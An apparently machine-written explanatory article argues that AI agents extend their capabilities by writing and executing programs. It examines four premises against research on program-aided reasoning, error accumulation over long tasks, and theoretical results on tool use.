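# Writing a program to solve a task instead of solving it directly: tool use as a source of AI capability

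## The argument that an agent can do more by writing programs

In program-writing, a language model writes code for a task, a computer runs the code, and the output supplies all or part of the answer. The alternative is direct solving, where the model works out the answer in its own text without running any code. On many tasks, a model that fails by direct solving succeeds by program-writing, much as a person who cannot multiply long numbers in their head can do it with a calculator. Such cases suggest that an agent can do more than its unaided accuracy (the share of tasks it gets right by direct solving) would indicate. The argument for this has four premises, each of which could be false.

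### Models, interpreters and the agent loop

Developers train a language model to predict text, and it answers by producing one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. For Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model produces each token using what training has left in its parameters and the text in its context window, the limited stretch it can look back on. Anthropic compares the context window to a working memory.

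A model can use that memory by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Later tokens can build on earlier ones, so the context window works like scratch paper. But the model still performs every step, including arithmetic, by predicting tokens, and a wrong digit stays in the context, where later steps can use it.

An interpreter is the software that runs the model's code, usually in the programming language Python, and returns the output or an error message. It follows the fixed rules of the language to carry out each instruction, rather than predicting the result as the model would.

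In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. When the tool is an interpreter, the model writes code, the surrounding software passes the code to the interpreter and puts the result into the context window, and the model reads the result and either revises the code or answers. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation for one such tool, gives the example of a model that keeps rewriting and retrying failed code until it runs. Code that runs can still produce output that doesn't answer the question.

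### One task done three ways

An agent can also call a tool that someone else has made, such as a calculator or a search engine, which falls between solving a task directly and writing a program. The agent chooses the input, but people fixed in advance what the tool does with it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, similarly separates the model's internal capabilities, the infrastructure that a system provides, and the code that the agent creates while working, which may be a throwaway tool or a skill it keeps for reuse. These categories overlap somewhat, because an agent that writes a program supplies the procedure but still relies on an interpreter and libraries that other people wrote.

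Adding up the digits of 2<sup>1000</sup> is a small puzzle that shows the difference. For 2<sup>15</sup>, which is 32,768, the sum is 3 + 2 + 7 + 6 + 8 = 26. *Problem 16*, a worked solution, uses the formula ⌊1 + 1000 · log<sub>10</sub> 2⌋ to find that 2<sup>1000</sup> has 302 digits.

Finding the sum of the digits of 2^1000 is easy to describe (double 1 a thousand times, then add the digits of the result) but laborious to do in text. Written in full, the doublings involve about 150,000 operations on single digits. Repeated squaring reduces them to nine squarings and five doublings, but the last squaring multiplies a 151-digit number by itself, which takes some 22,800 single-digit products by the school method. Adding the digits then takes another 301 additions. If a model had all 302 digits in front of it and got each addition right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would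 complete all 301 without an error about 5% of the time. A wrong total would not look wrong, either, because even a guess based on the average digit, 302 × 4.5 = 1,359, is within seven of the true answer.

A pocket calculator prevents mistakes in the individual additions, but the agent still has to make several hundred calls in the right order and copy the numbers between them. The calculator's display also can't fit 302 digits.

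The program is one line of Python:

`sum(map(int, str(2**1000)))`

Working from the inside out, the program computes the power, converts the number to text, turns each character back into a digit, and adds the digits. The output is 1366. A similar short program in *#16* (2015), another published solution, took about 0.0001 seconds.

This line answers only one question. If the agent replaces 1000 with a variable, the program can answer the same question for any exponent. *project_euler.problem_016.sol2* documents a function of this sort, with 1366 for the exponent 1000, 76 for 50, 31 for 20 and 26 for 15. The general version can be reused with almost no extra work, and it is also easier to check. If the agent writes the power as `2^1000`, the way people often type it, Python treats the caret as an operation on binary digits. The result is 1002, and the program returns a digit sum of 3 without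 raising an error. For the exponent 15, the same faulty function returns 4, and anyone who adds up the digits of 32,768 can see that the answer should be 26. But a general program can also fail in more ways. Recent versions of Python raise an error by default when converting a whole number of more than 4,300 digits to text, so the function stops working for exponents above roughly 14,300.

The puzzle is a flawed test because a model could give the answer, 1366, from memory, without working it out or writing a program. The puzzle comes from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and *Power Digit Sum* records that 246,422 people had solved it since it was published in 2002. The answer is on many web pages, so an experimenter should pick a less familiar exponent.

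### Where the method came from

Developers first gave language models ready-made tools. LaMDA, an early dialogue model from Google, had a calculator and a translator, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In November 2022, two groups posted papers in which the model wrote its own programs.

In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) gave a model a few worked examples with reasoning steps written partly or entirely in code. They left out the final answers because an interpreter would compute them by running the model's code. The model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code, and the main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Codex solved 72.0% of them with PAL, while PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model, solved 56.9% with step-by-step text. The paper reports this difference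 as a 15-point gain.

That comparison changes the model as well as the method. Codex with step-by-step text reached 65.6%, so the method alone added 6.4 points. The gain was modest because half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the arithmetic is seldom hard. Gao and colleagues therefore built GSM-HARD by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On these questions, Codex with text fell to 23.1% (the paper's running text gives 20.1%), while Codex with PAL still reached about 61%. The method's advantage was therefore close to 40 points with the same model.

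To find out why the step-by-step text failed, the paper compares the written reasoning for the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, which means the model had kept the same plan but made arithmetic errors. The paper's opening example, however, shows an error in the plan. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The text subtracts the returned loaves and arrives at 62, while the program adds them and gets 74. The text's arithmetic is correct, so an interpreter following the same plan would also have produced 62.

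*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gave three reasons for having a program do the computing instead of the model. Models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers, they cannot solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations, and they are very inefficient at expressing a step that repeats many times. Across eight sets of word problems and financial questions, writing programs scored about 12 points higher on average than reasoning step by step in text. The gap was widest on questions with numbers in the millions. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, writing programs raised Codex's accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5% and that of GPT-4, a stronger model, from 58.2% to 74.0%.

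Chen and colleagues also compared giving a model a ready-made tool with having it write its own programs. On GSM8K, Codex scored 63.1% with text alone, 65.4% when a calculator corrected the equations in that text, and 71.6% when it wrote programs. They attributed the calculator's small gain to its rigid method of picking equations out of the text, which missed many of them. A calculator that caught more equations might have closed part of the gap with program-writing.

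The preprint *PAL* (2022) tested whether writing code was enough to produce the gain, without running it. When Codex wrote Python and then predicted the output itself, it solved 23.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 72.0% when an interpreter ran the code.

Writing programs to solve tasks has since become ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, current Claude models run code when a request involves large numbers, many steps or data analysis, and answer simple arithmetic directly. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* says that developers switch the tool on and the model decides when to use it. Models also no longer need examples in the prompt to work this way. Hu and colleagues describe a progression from prompting to training on demonstrations of tool use, and then to reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that work. The model in *Teaching Language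 Models to Think in Code* (2026), which was trained this way, writes an average of 349 lines of code per problem, compared with five lines in PAL's bakery program.

### The four premises

The argument that an agent can do more by writing programs runs as follows.

1. For some tasks the agent can state a correct procedure but cannot carry it out reliably by direct solving.
2. A computer carries out the procedure without the agent's slips.
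3. The agent can write the procedure as a correct program, or find and repair the program's mistakes.
4. What the agent achieves with that program counts among the things it can do.

If all four premises hold of the same tasks, an agent's capabilities include some tasks that it fails when it tries to solve them directly. The premises must hold of the same tasks because an agent might be unable to write code for any of the procedures it fails to carry out in text. Premises 1 and 3 could then each be true of some tasks, but the conclusion would not follow.

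*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates a solution into two stages, stating the reasoning and executing it, and either can go wrong. Premise 1 depends on this division and would be false if agents failed only at the first stage. The bakery problem is a first-stage failure, and if all 25 questions that Gao and colleagues examined had been like it, handing the plan to an interpreter would not have helped. Premise 1 could also become false as models improve. If a model could do every calculation in text as reliably as it states the method, no tasks of the required kind would remain. Even before then, an example that supports premise 1 for one model may not support it for the next.

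*PAL* describes the interpreter as "correct by construction, given the right program". Premise 2 covers only the first half of that phrase, not whether the program is the right one. It would be false if a computer failed to do what the procedure requires. Number formats can cause trouble, since *Problem 16* points out that ordinary built-in number types cannot hold 2<sup>1000</sup>, so in many languages the one-line program has no direct equivalent. Running time can also be a problem. Trying every order of twenty items means trying about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, which takes 77 years at a billion a second, and Google Cloud stops a run after 30 seconds. For a task like that, the agent can state a correct procedure and write it down without error, but still get no result.

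Premise 3 would be false of an agent that was as likely to make errors turning a procedure into code as following it by hand, and such models have existed. In the PAL experiments, text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model with little skill at code, did better on GSM8K with step-by-step text than with programs. Its successors text-davinci-002 and 003 did better with programs. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, solved at most 12.7% of GSM8K with Chen and colleagues' method, while Codex solved 71.6%.

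Under the second half of premise 3, the agent's first draft can be bad, provided the agent can tell that it is bad. Whether it can tell depends largely on the kind of mistake. An agent that leaves `str` out of the digit-sum program gets an error message that points to the faulty line, because Python cannot step through a number digit by digit. An agent that types the caret gets 3, which is a silent error, a wrong output in the expected form. If agents regularly made silent errors and had no way to notice them, the repair clause would add little to the argument. The premise does not require perfection, though. To gain on a task, an agent has to end up with a correct program more often than it gets the right answer in text.

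No measurement of accuracy could settle premise 4, because its truth depends partly on whether one is asking about the model or the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as a setup that combines one or more models with other components, such as an interpreter. Someone who asks what the system can do will credit it with the answer, 1366. Someone who asks what the model can do may reply that the model wrote a line of code and Python did the sum, which would make premise 4 false. The premise would be false even for the system if the program had come from elsewhere, for example if a person had supplied it or the agent had copied it from one of the many web pages that carry it.

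## Why running a program beats working through the steps

An agent that gets each step of a procedure right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake in about 37% of its attempts, since 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37. It will complete 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. So premise 1, that an agent can state a correct procedure without being able to carry it out reliably, can hold even for an agent that rarely gets a step wrong, if the task is long. Premise 2 is that a computer avoids these slips. If so, task length should matter much less when the agent writes a program.

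### How errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p<sup>t</sup>*, and a model that must succeed with probability *s* can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, a step accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693, and 99.99% allows about 6,900. Models with 99% and 99.99% accuracy would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can do tasks a hundred times as long.

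The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show how real models differ. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right by turn 15.

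Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model went wrong at turn 100, so long tasks are harder than the formula predicts. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that had learned to reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

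Self-correction lowers an agent's error rate per step from *ε* to *ε*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of its mistakes that it catches and repairs. With an error rate of 0.1%, catching nine mistakes in ten raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, and the chance of completing 10,000 from almost nothing to 37%. The agent can then do longer tasks, but unless it catches every mistake, it will still usually fail at tasks that are long enough.

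Reasoning models can carry out many steps before making an error. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Still, a two-line Python loop would add two million numbers as reliably as two thousand.

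Errors can also be concentrated in a few steps, which an average error rate doesn't show. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places by slides and jumps, and had them produce each move separately. Most moves almost never went wrong, but on a few hard ones the reasoning model o4-mini erred more than half the time. A majority vote among many attempts helps when errors are random, and it worked for the Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare at every step. It fails on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping because most attempts agree on the same wrong move.

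The solution with 13 pieces a side takes 195 moves. A model with random errors and 99% accuracy per move would complete it 14% of the time, but a model that always got the same two moves wrong would have the same average accuracy and never complete it. Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy that needs no program. When o4-mini decided each move in isolation, it failed beyond 11 pieces. They then had it work out eight moves ahead before choosing whenever its attempts at a move differed, and it solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles.

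An agent that writes a program can still make mistakes, but its chances to make one depend on the program's length, not on how many steps the program runs. If an agent gets each line right 99% of the time, a ten-line program is correct about 90% of the time, whether its loop runs a hundred times or ten million. But a mistake inside the loop recurs on every pass.

### The same code, simulated and run

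This arithmetic suggests that running the code matters more than writing it. Comparing text with program-writing can't confirm that, because two things change at once: the model expresses its solution in code, and a computer carries it out. The PAL preprint separated the two for one model, Codex, on one set of word problems. Tong and colleagues did so on a larger scale, by comparing three ways of solving the same problem:

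- The model reasons in words and answers.
- The model writes a Python program, works out in text what the program would do, and answers.
- Python runs that same program, and its output is the answer.

The 1,113 problems came from 40 kinds of task with answers that a computer can check, including arithmetic, geometry, sorting, searching text and finding routes through networks. Six models attempted each problem three times by each method, which makes 20,034 comparisons.

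| Tasks | Reasoning in words | Simulating the code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |
| Three arithmetic tasks | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Six NP-hard tasks | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Writing code without running it made no detectable difference. The gap between reasoning in words and simulating code was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.47 points. The gain was largest on the NP-hard tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, for which no known method is fast in every case.

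In 33.08% of the comparisons, running the program gave the right answer and simulating it did not. The reverse happened in 1.61%. By subtraction, both methods succeeded in 15.76%, so when a program produced the right answer, the model that wrote it reached that answer by simulation only about a third of the time. In the 33.08%, the model stated a correct procedure and wrote it as a correct program but failed to carry it out in text, while the computer succeeded. Premises 1, 2 and 3 therefore all held on the same problems, as the argument requires.

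The 1.61% is an upper limit on how often a model rescued a flawed program by simulating it sensibly, because in some of those cases the model may have ignored its code and answered from the question. Tong and colleagues also tested whether code leaves out something useful that prose would contain. They had models translate their programs into prose, then supplied that prose along with the question. With ten example translations to follow, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% from the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its own original reasoning. The program therefore contained most of what the original reasoning contributed.

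On ten of the 40 tasks, including scheduling and some sorting problems, no model got a single answer right with any of the three methods. Of the program failures, 70% were silent errors, which points to premise 3. About 9% were programs that ran past the time limit. These count against premise 2, although a more efficient program might have finished.

All six models were small or fairly old: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, 2.0 and 2.5. On a subset of 350 problems, the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% by reasoning in words, 41.43% by simulating code and 54.01% by running it, so running code beat simulating it by about 13 points. That figure slightly overstates the gain, because the percentages leave out some responses, apparently ones in the wrong format. Out of all 350 problems, GPT-5.4 got 145 right by simulating code and 175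 by running it, a gain of under nine points.

Claude Opus 4.6's published scores were 52.73% in words, 73.42% by simulating the code and 77.54% by running it, so running again scored highest. But the simulating score covers only 158 responses and the running score only 138. Out of 350 problems, Opus got 174 right in words, 116 by simulating and 107 by running, which reverses the order. With so many responses missing, the comparison is close to worthless as evidence for either side. The main experiment makes a strong case for running code with the models it tested, but it leaves open how much a stronger model would gain on problems of this size.

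### Reconstructing a Boolean circuit

Making a task longer is one way to test stronger models. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task whose length they could set exactly. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) A hidden rule, equivalent to a circuit of logic gates, turns a row of bits into one output bit. The rule consists of many small checks, each of which uses its own switch bit and three of 12 data bits. A check passes if its switch is on and all three data bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of checks pass and 0 otherwise.

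The model receives the first *g* checks and 32 example rows with their outputs, and it has to name the three data bits that the next check uses. The number *g* is the depth of the problem. In every example row, the switch for the next check is on and all later switches are off. A solver can therefore proceed as follows:

1. In each row, count how many of the known checks pass.
2. Compare the count with the output. If five known checks pass and the output is 0, the unknown check must have passed too, because six is even.
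3. Collect the rows in which the unknown check passed, and keep the data bits that are 1 in all of them.

Enough rows rule out every choice except the three correct bits. Three bits can be chosen from 12 in 220 ways, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time. Koplow and colleagues drew each check at random, so earlier checks don't help predict the next one.

Each step in this procedure is easy, but there are many steps. About half of the known switches are on in each row, so at depth 255 there are around 128 checks to evaluate in each of 32 rows, or about 4,000 in total. A single mistake reverses the conclusion for its row. At 99.9% accuracy per check, the chance of getting all 4,000 right is about 2%.

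Koplow and colleagues tested two frontier models, Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6, with high reasoning effort:

| Depth | Model | Right without code | Right with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Sol 5.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 127 | Sol 5.6 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | Sol 5.6 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |

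At depth 15, both models could often do the task in text, so they had some grasp of the method. At depths 127 and 255, their performance without code was close to guessing. Four of Sol's six failures with code at depth 255 were server errors.

Koplow and colleagues tested whether access to an interpreter might help for reasons other than execution, such as giving a model a chance to review its work or leading it to a better method through writing a program. They used two small reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. After each model had solved a problem at depth 31 with code, they switched off execution, left the successful program and its output in view, and posed the next problem, at depth 32. The model could make one prediction and revise it three times. Neither model did better than guessing. The larger one was right 0.4% of the time, and the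 smaller one went from 0.2% to 0% over its revisions.

Koplow and colleagues did not run that control on Opus or Sol, which are much better at following a procedure in text. An interpreter was also not always enough for the small models. Versions without training in long reasoning still lost accuracy as depth increased, even when they could run code. At depth 127, one run was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the 4-billion-parameter one needed several rounds of running and revising.

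Running code added little overhead here. At depth 31, responses with code used at most about 35% more tokens on average than responses without it. For the 30-billion-parameter models, they often used fewer, since a short program replaced a long calculation in text. The programs ran in under a second.

The result is about as clear as evidence for premises 1 and 2 can be, partly because Koplow and colleagues designed the task to have no shortcuts in text, and a short program solves it. It shows that strong models can fail solely because they can't run a program, but not how often this happens on ordinary work.

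### Two theorems about what an interpreter adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that a model with an interpreter can do things that the same model can't do in text. Their proofs concern trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence that a model produces in response to a prompt, including any calls to a tool and the results that come back. They use three definitions:

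- The *support* of a model is the set of trajectories that it has any chance of producing, meaning those with a probability above zero.
- The *empirical support* is the set of trajectories with a probability of at least *ε*, where *ε* is some chosen threshold above zero.
- The *feasible support* under a budget *B* is a set of strategies, where two trajectories share a strategy if they use the same core algorithm. A strategy belongs to the set if the model has a nonzero probability of carrying it out within *B* tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

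The first two definitions come from earlier work on reinforcement learning. According to that work, training a model that works purely in text only shifts probability among trajectories it could already produce. Lin and Xu argue that a tool removes this limit.

Lin and Xu's theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of the same model with a tool. They argue that adding the tool loses nothing because the model can always leave it unused and produce the same text as before.

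The argument that a model gains something from tools uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. Suppose that a solution has to include the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle gets the string in one call, while a text-only model has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. The trajectory is therefore 2<sup>*m*</sup> times less probable for the text-only model, so one can choose a threshold between the two probabilities.

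The two halves of this proof need different definitions of support. The argument that the model can leave the tool alone works for plain support, where any probability above zero counts, but the theorem is about empirical support, where the probability must pass a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a text-only model produces a certain solution 2% of the time. Given an interpreter, the model calls it in most attempts and produces the text-only solution just 0.5% of the time. The solution is then in the text-only model's empirical support but not in the other's. Restating the theorem for plain support doesn't help, because a lucky guess of the oracle's string also has a probability above zero, so the text-only model's support already includes the solution that the tool was supposed to add.

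Counting only the trajectories that end in a right answer repairs the theorem. In the oracle problem, a text-only model can get a right answer only by a lucky guess. If *m* is large enough, none of those guesses reaches the threshold. The text-only model's set is then empty, which makes it a subset of any other set.

Even so, the proof fits a tool that looks up information, such as a search engine, and has little to do with running programs. No procedure generates a random oracle's output, so neither careful work nor a Python interpreter could produce it. Lin and Xu offer SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical counterpart. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle follow step by step, so the difficulty there is the amount of work.

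Lin and Xu's theorem about feasible support concerns the amount of work a task takes. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model working in text has to write out every number. Lin and Xu's experiments limited responses to 16,384 tokens, so at ten tokens per number, a model would get through only about 1,600 numbers. Solving 1,000 linear equations takes a single call to a Python library, but eliminating the variables in text takes roughly a billion operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of equations.

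The theorem's proof supports the statement that for every token budget *B* there is a problem size *n<sub>B</sub>* at which the written-out procedure needs more than *B* tokens and the program still fits. The printed theorem instead puts the size before the budget: for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, there is a problem size such that, for any token budget, the feasible support of the text-only model is a strict subset of that of the model with a tool. This order is wrong because the written-out procedure has a finite length at any given size, so a large enough budget would fit it.

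That statement holds only under further conditions. The number of tokens needed stays constant only if the data stay outside the context window. Sorting a list that is in the prompt takes more tokens as the list grows, with or without an interpreter, because the prompt counts toward the budget. The theorem is about a given algorithm, but a model can sometimes reach the same answer with a shorter one. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one would exceed the budget, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total in one line. A token budget also doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes 77 years to finish counts as feasible.

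Both theorems concern what a model could produce, however rarely. A model that wrote a working program once in a trillion attempts would have that strategy in its feasible support. Only an experiment can establish how well a model uses its interpreter in practice.

### What a trained model did with an interpreter

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to Python. They compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B working in text. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. A high *k* gives an idea of what a model can do at all, rather than what it does reliably. The test problems came from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from the 512 hardest suitable problems in the Omni-MATH collection.

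| Problems | Attempts | With code | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The model with code did better at every value of *k* on all three sets. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, and the model's lead at 256 attempts is only two problems in one year and three in the other, so the Omni-MATH result provides most of the evidence.

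The comparison is flawed because the model with code had also received extra training in mathematics, and the text-only model had not. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning in text raises accuracy on a single attempt but does not extend what a model can solve in hundreds of attempts. If that holds here, training alone would not explain the gap at 256 attempts. A fairer comparison would have used a text-only model with the same training. Lin and Xu trained one but did not include it.

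On Omni-MATH, 15.4% of the problems were solved within 256 attempts only by the model with code, and 1.8% (about nine problems) only by the text-only model. Some of those nine may be due to chance, but such cases would also be expected if gaining a tool can push some text solutions below the threshold, as in the counterexample to the theorem.

The benefit appears to extend beyond problems that amount to a calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. The model with code had its largest lead on the highest-rated problems, but it also led by about nine points at 256 attempts on the lowest-rated ones.

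Lin and Xu read the model's solutions and describe three ways it used code. One was to reduce the original problem to a version that a program could search. For example, one problem was to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers up to 100, for which a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* of another can be inscribed in a circle. The model derived an equation that any such polygon has to satisfy, then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs and found that the equation had a solution for 940 of them.

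Another use was exploration. When asked for the largest value of a constant, the model worked out a candidate, √3, from a simple case. It then ran short programs to compute other cases, found nothing that contradicted the candidate, and argued for it in algebra. The programs supplied evidence for an answer the model reached in text. The remaining use was calculation. In a geometry problem, for example, the model settled on a method in words and then used a program to carry out the coordinate calculations.

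On AIME 2025, the model first ran a program after about 4,000 tokens on average, and it ran 1.3 programs per problem. Lin and Xu changed the training to reward earlier use, which brought the first program forward to about 1,000 tokens and raised the number of programs to 3.3 per problem. Having an interpreter helped this model a good deal, but using it sooner and more often did not measurably change accuracy.

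### Whether longer reasoning could replace the interpreter

One theoretical objection is that a model that could write as much as it liked could simulate any program in text, so an interpreter would add nothing to what it can compute. Proofs support this objection. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits the computation per token, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer that can write intermediate tokens and read them back is strictly more powerful than one that must answer immediately.

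How much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve many sequential problems that it otherwise couldn't solve.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves a stronger result for transformers close to those in practical use. Such a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps the machine takes plus the length of its input.

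The finite size of context windows is a weaker objection than it looks. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example, whereas the theory allows inputs of any length. But Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse a model that stops from time to time, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. Its context needs to be only as large as the memory the simulated program uses, however long the program runs.

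The total number of tokens still grows with the running time. An ordinary processor performs about a billion basic operations in a second. At one token per operation and 100 tokens per second, a model would need nearly four months to write them out. It would also have to make fewer than one mistake per billion tokens to have an even chance of finishing without an error. That error rate is about 100,000 times lower than GPT-5's when adding numbers.

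The proofs also concern transformers whose parameters a mathematician has chosen, and Brösamle and Eckstein say that training won't necessarily find such parameters. Their own experiment is fairly encouraging, though. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku, and the ones that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Transformers of the same size that kept all their working in view failed once that working grew too long.

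The objection is correct that an interpreter doesn't let a transformer compute anything it couldn't compute with unlimited text and no errors. But no agent has unlimited text, and premise 1 only requires that the agent can't carry out a procedure reliably. Better models may well make the interpreter unnecessary for a task of a few hundred steps, but for a task of a billion steps they would have to improve enormously and would still be very slow.

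The objection also depends on the model being able to look back at what it has written. State space models, an alternative to transformers, can't do this because they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, which lets them process long texts with less computation. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove that such a model must fail on any task where the number of possible answers keeps growing with the size of the problem, however long it reasons in text.

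The reason is simple. A memory of *b* bits has at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> states, and once the model has read the question, everything it writes depends on which state it is in. Written reasoning can't recover information that the memory has already lost. When there are far more than 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible answers, as there are for sums of very long numbers, the model has no way to tell all the questions apart. A single tool call doesn't help either, because the model has to fit the result into the same memory before writing its answer. (A program that saved the answer to a file would get around this, but the proof assumes that the model writes the answer itself.)

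Repeated tool calls remove the limit. Malach and colleagues gave models a tool that moves a pointer along the text and reads one token at a time, and trained them on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. Mamba, a state space model, then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Models with no tool, or with only a single call, learned little that carried over to longer numbers. A Mamba model trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers also worked on 1,000-digit numbers.

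The tool in these experiments only supplied memory, and the models performed every step of the addition themselves. Their success shows that a model can be extremely reliable over thousands of steps if it has trained on exactly that procedure and each step depends on only a few digits. It does not show that a general-purpose model can do the same with a procedure it has just thought of. Training also did not always produce such reliability. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, the best of ten Mamba models trained on up to eight disks solved 49% of puzzles with 12 disks.

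## Programs that perform better than the model that wrote them

The programs described so far did what the model would have done itself if it could carry out any number of steps without error. A stronger claim is that a program can reach results that the model could not find by working in text and might not recognise as good. For example, a model that can't tell a strong chess move from a weak one may still be able to write a program that finds strong moves.

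A program might outperform the model that wrote it for three reasons. First, a computer can search through millions of possibilities in the time a model takes to write a sentence. Second, a model can write many drafts and keep the one that scores highest. If each draft has a 1% chance of being good, 500 independent drafts will include at least one good one 99% of the time, and scoring the drafts can identify it even if the model can't. Third, models remember many published algorithms and software libraries, so a program can use methods that the model could not have invented or carried out in text.

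### How a chess program searches

Many chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that both players choose their best moves. The program generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions by some rule, such as the value of each side's remaining pieces, and then works backwards to score the earlier moves. Suppose that after move A, the opponent's replies leave the player either three points ahead or one behind, and that after move B they leave the player either one ahead or level. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the player, so A is worth −1, B is worth 0, and the program plays B.

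If every chess position had 30 legal moves, a move and a reply would give 900 lines of play, and two moves by each side would give 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000. At ten tokens per line and 100 tokens per second, a model would need more than 22 hours to write them out. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, measured the search speed of chess engines that AI agents had written. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second, so it could examine 810,000 positions in about a fifth of a second.

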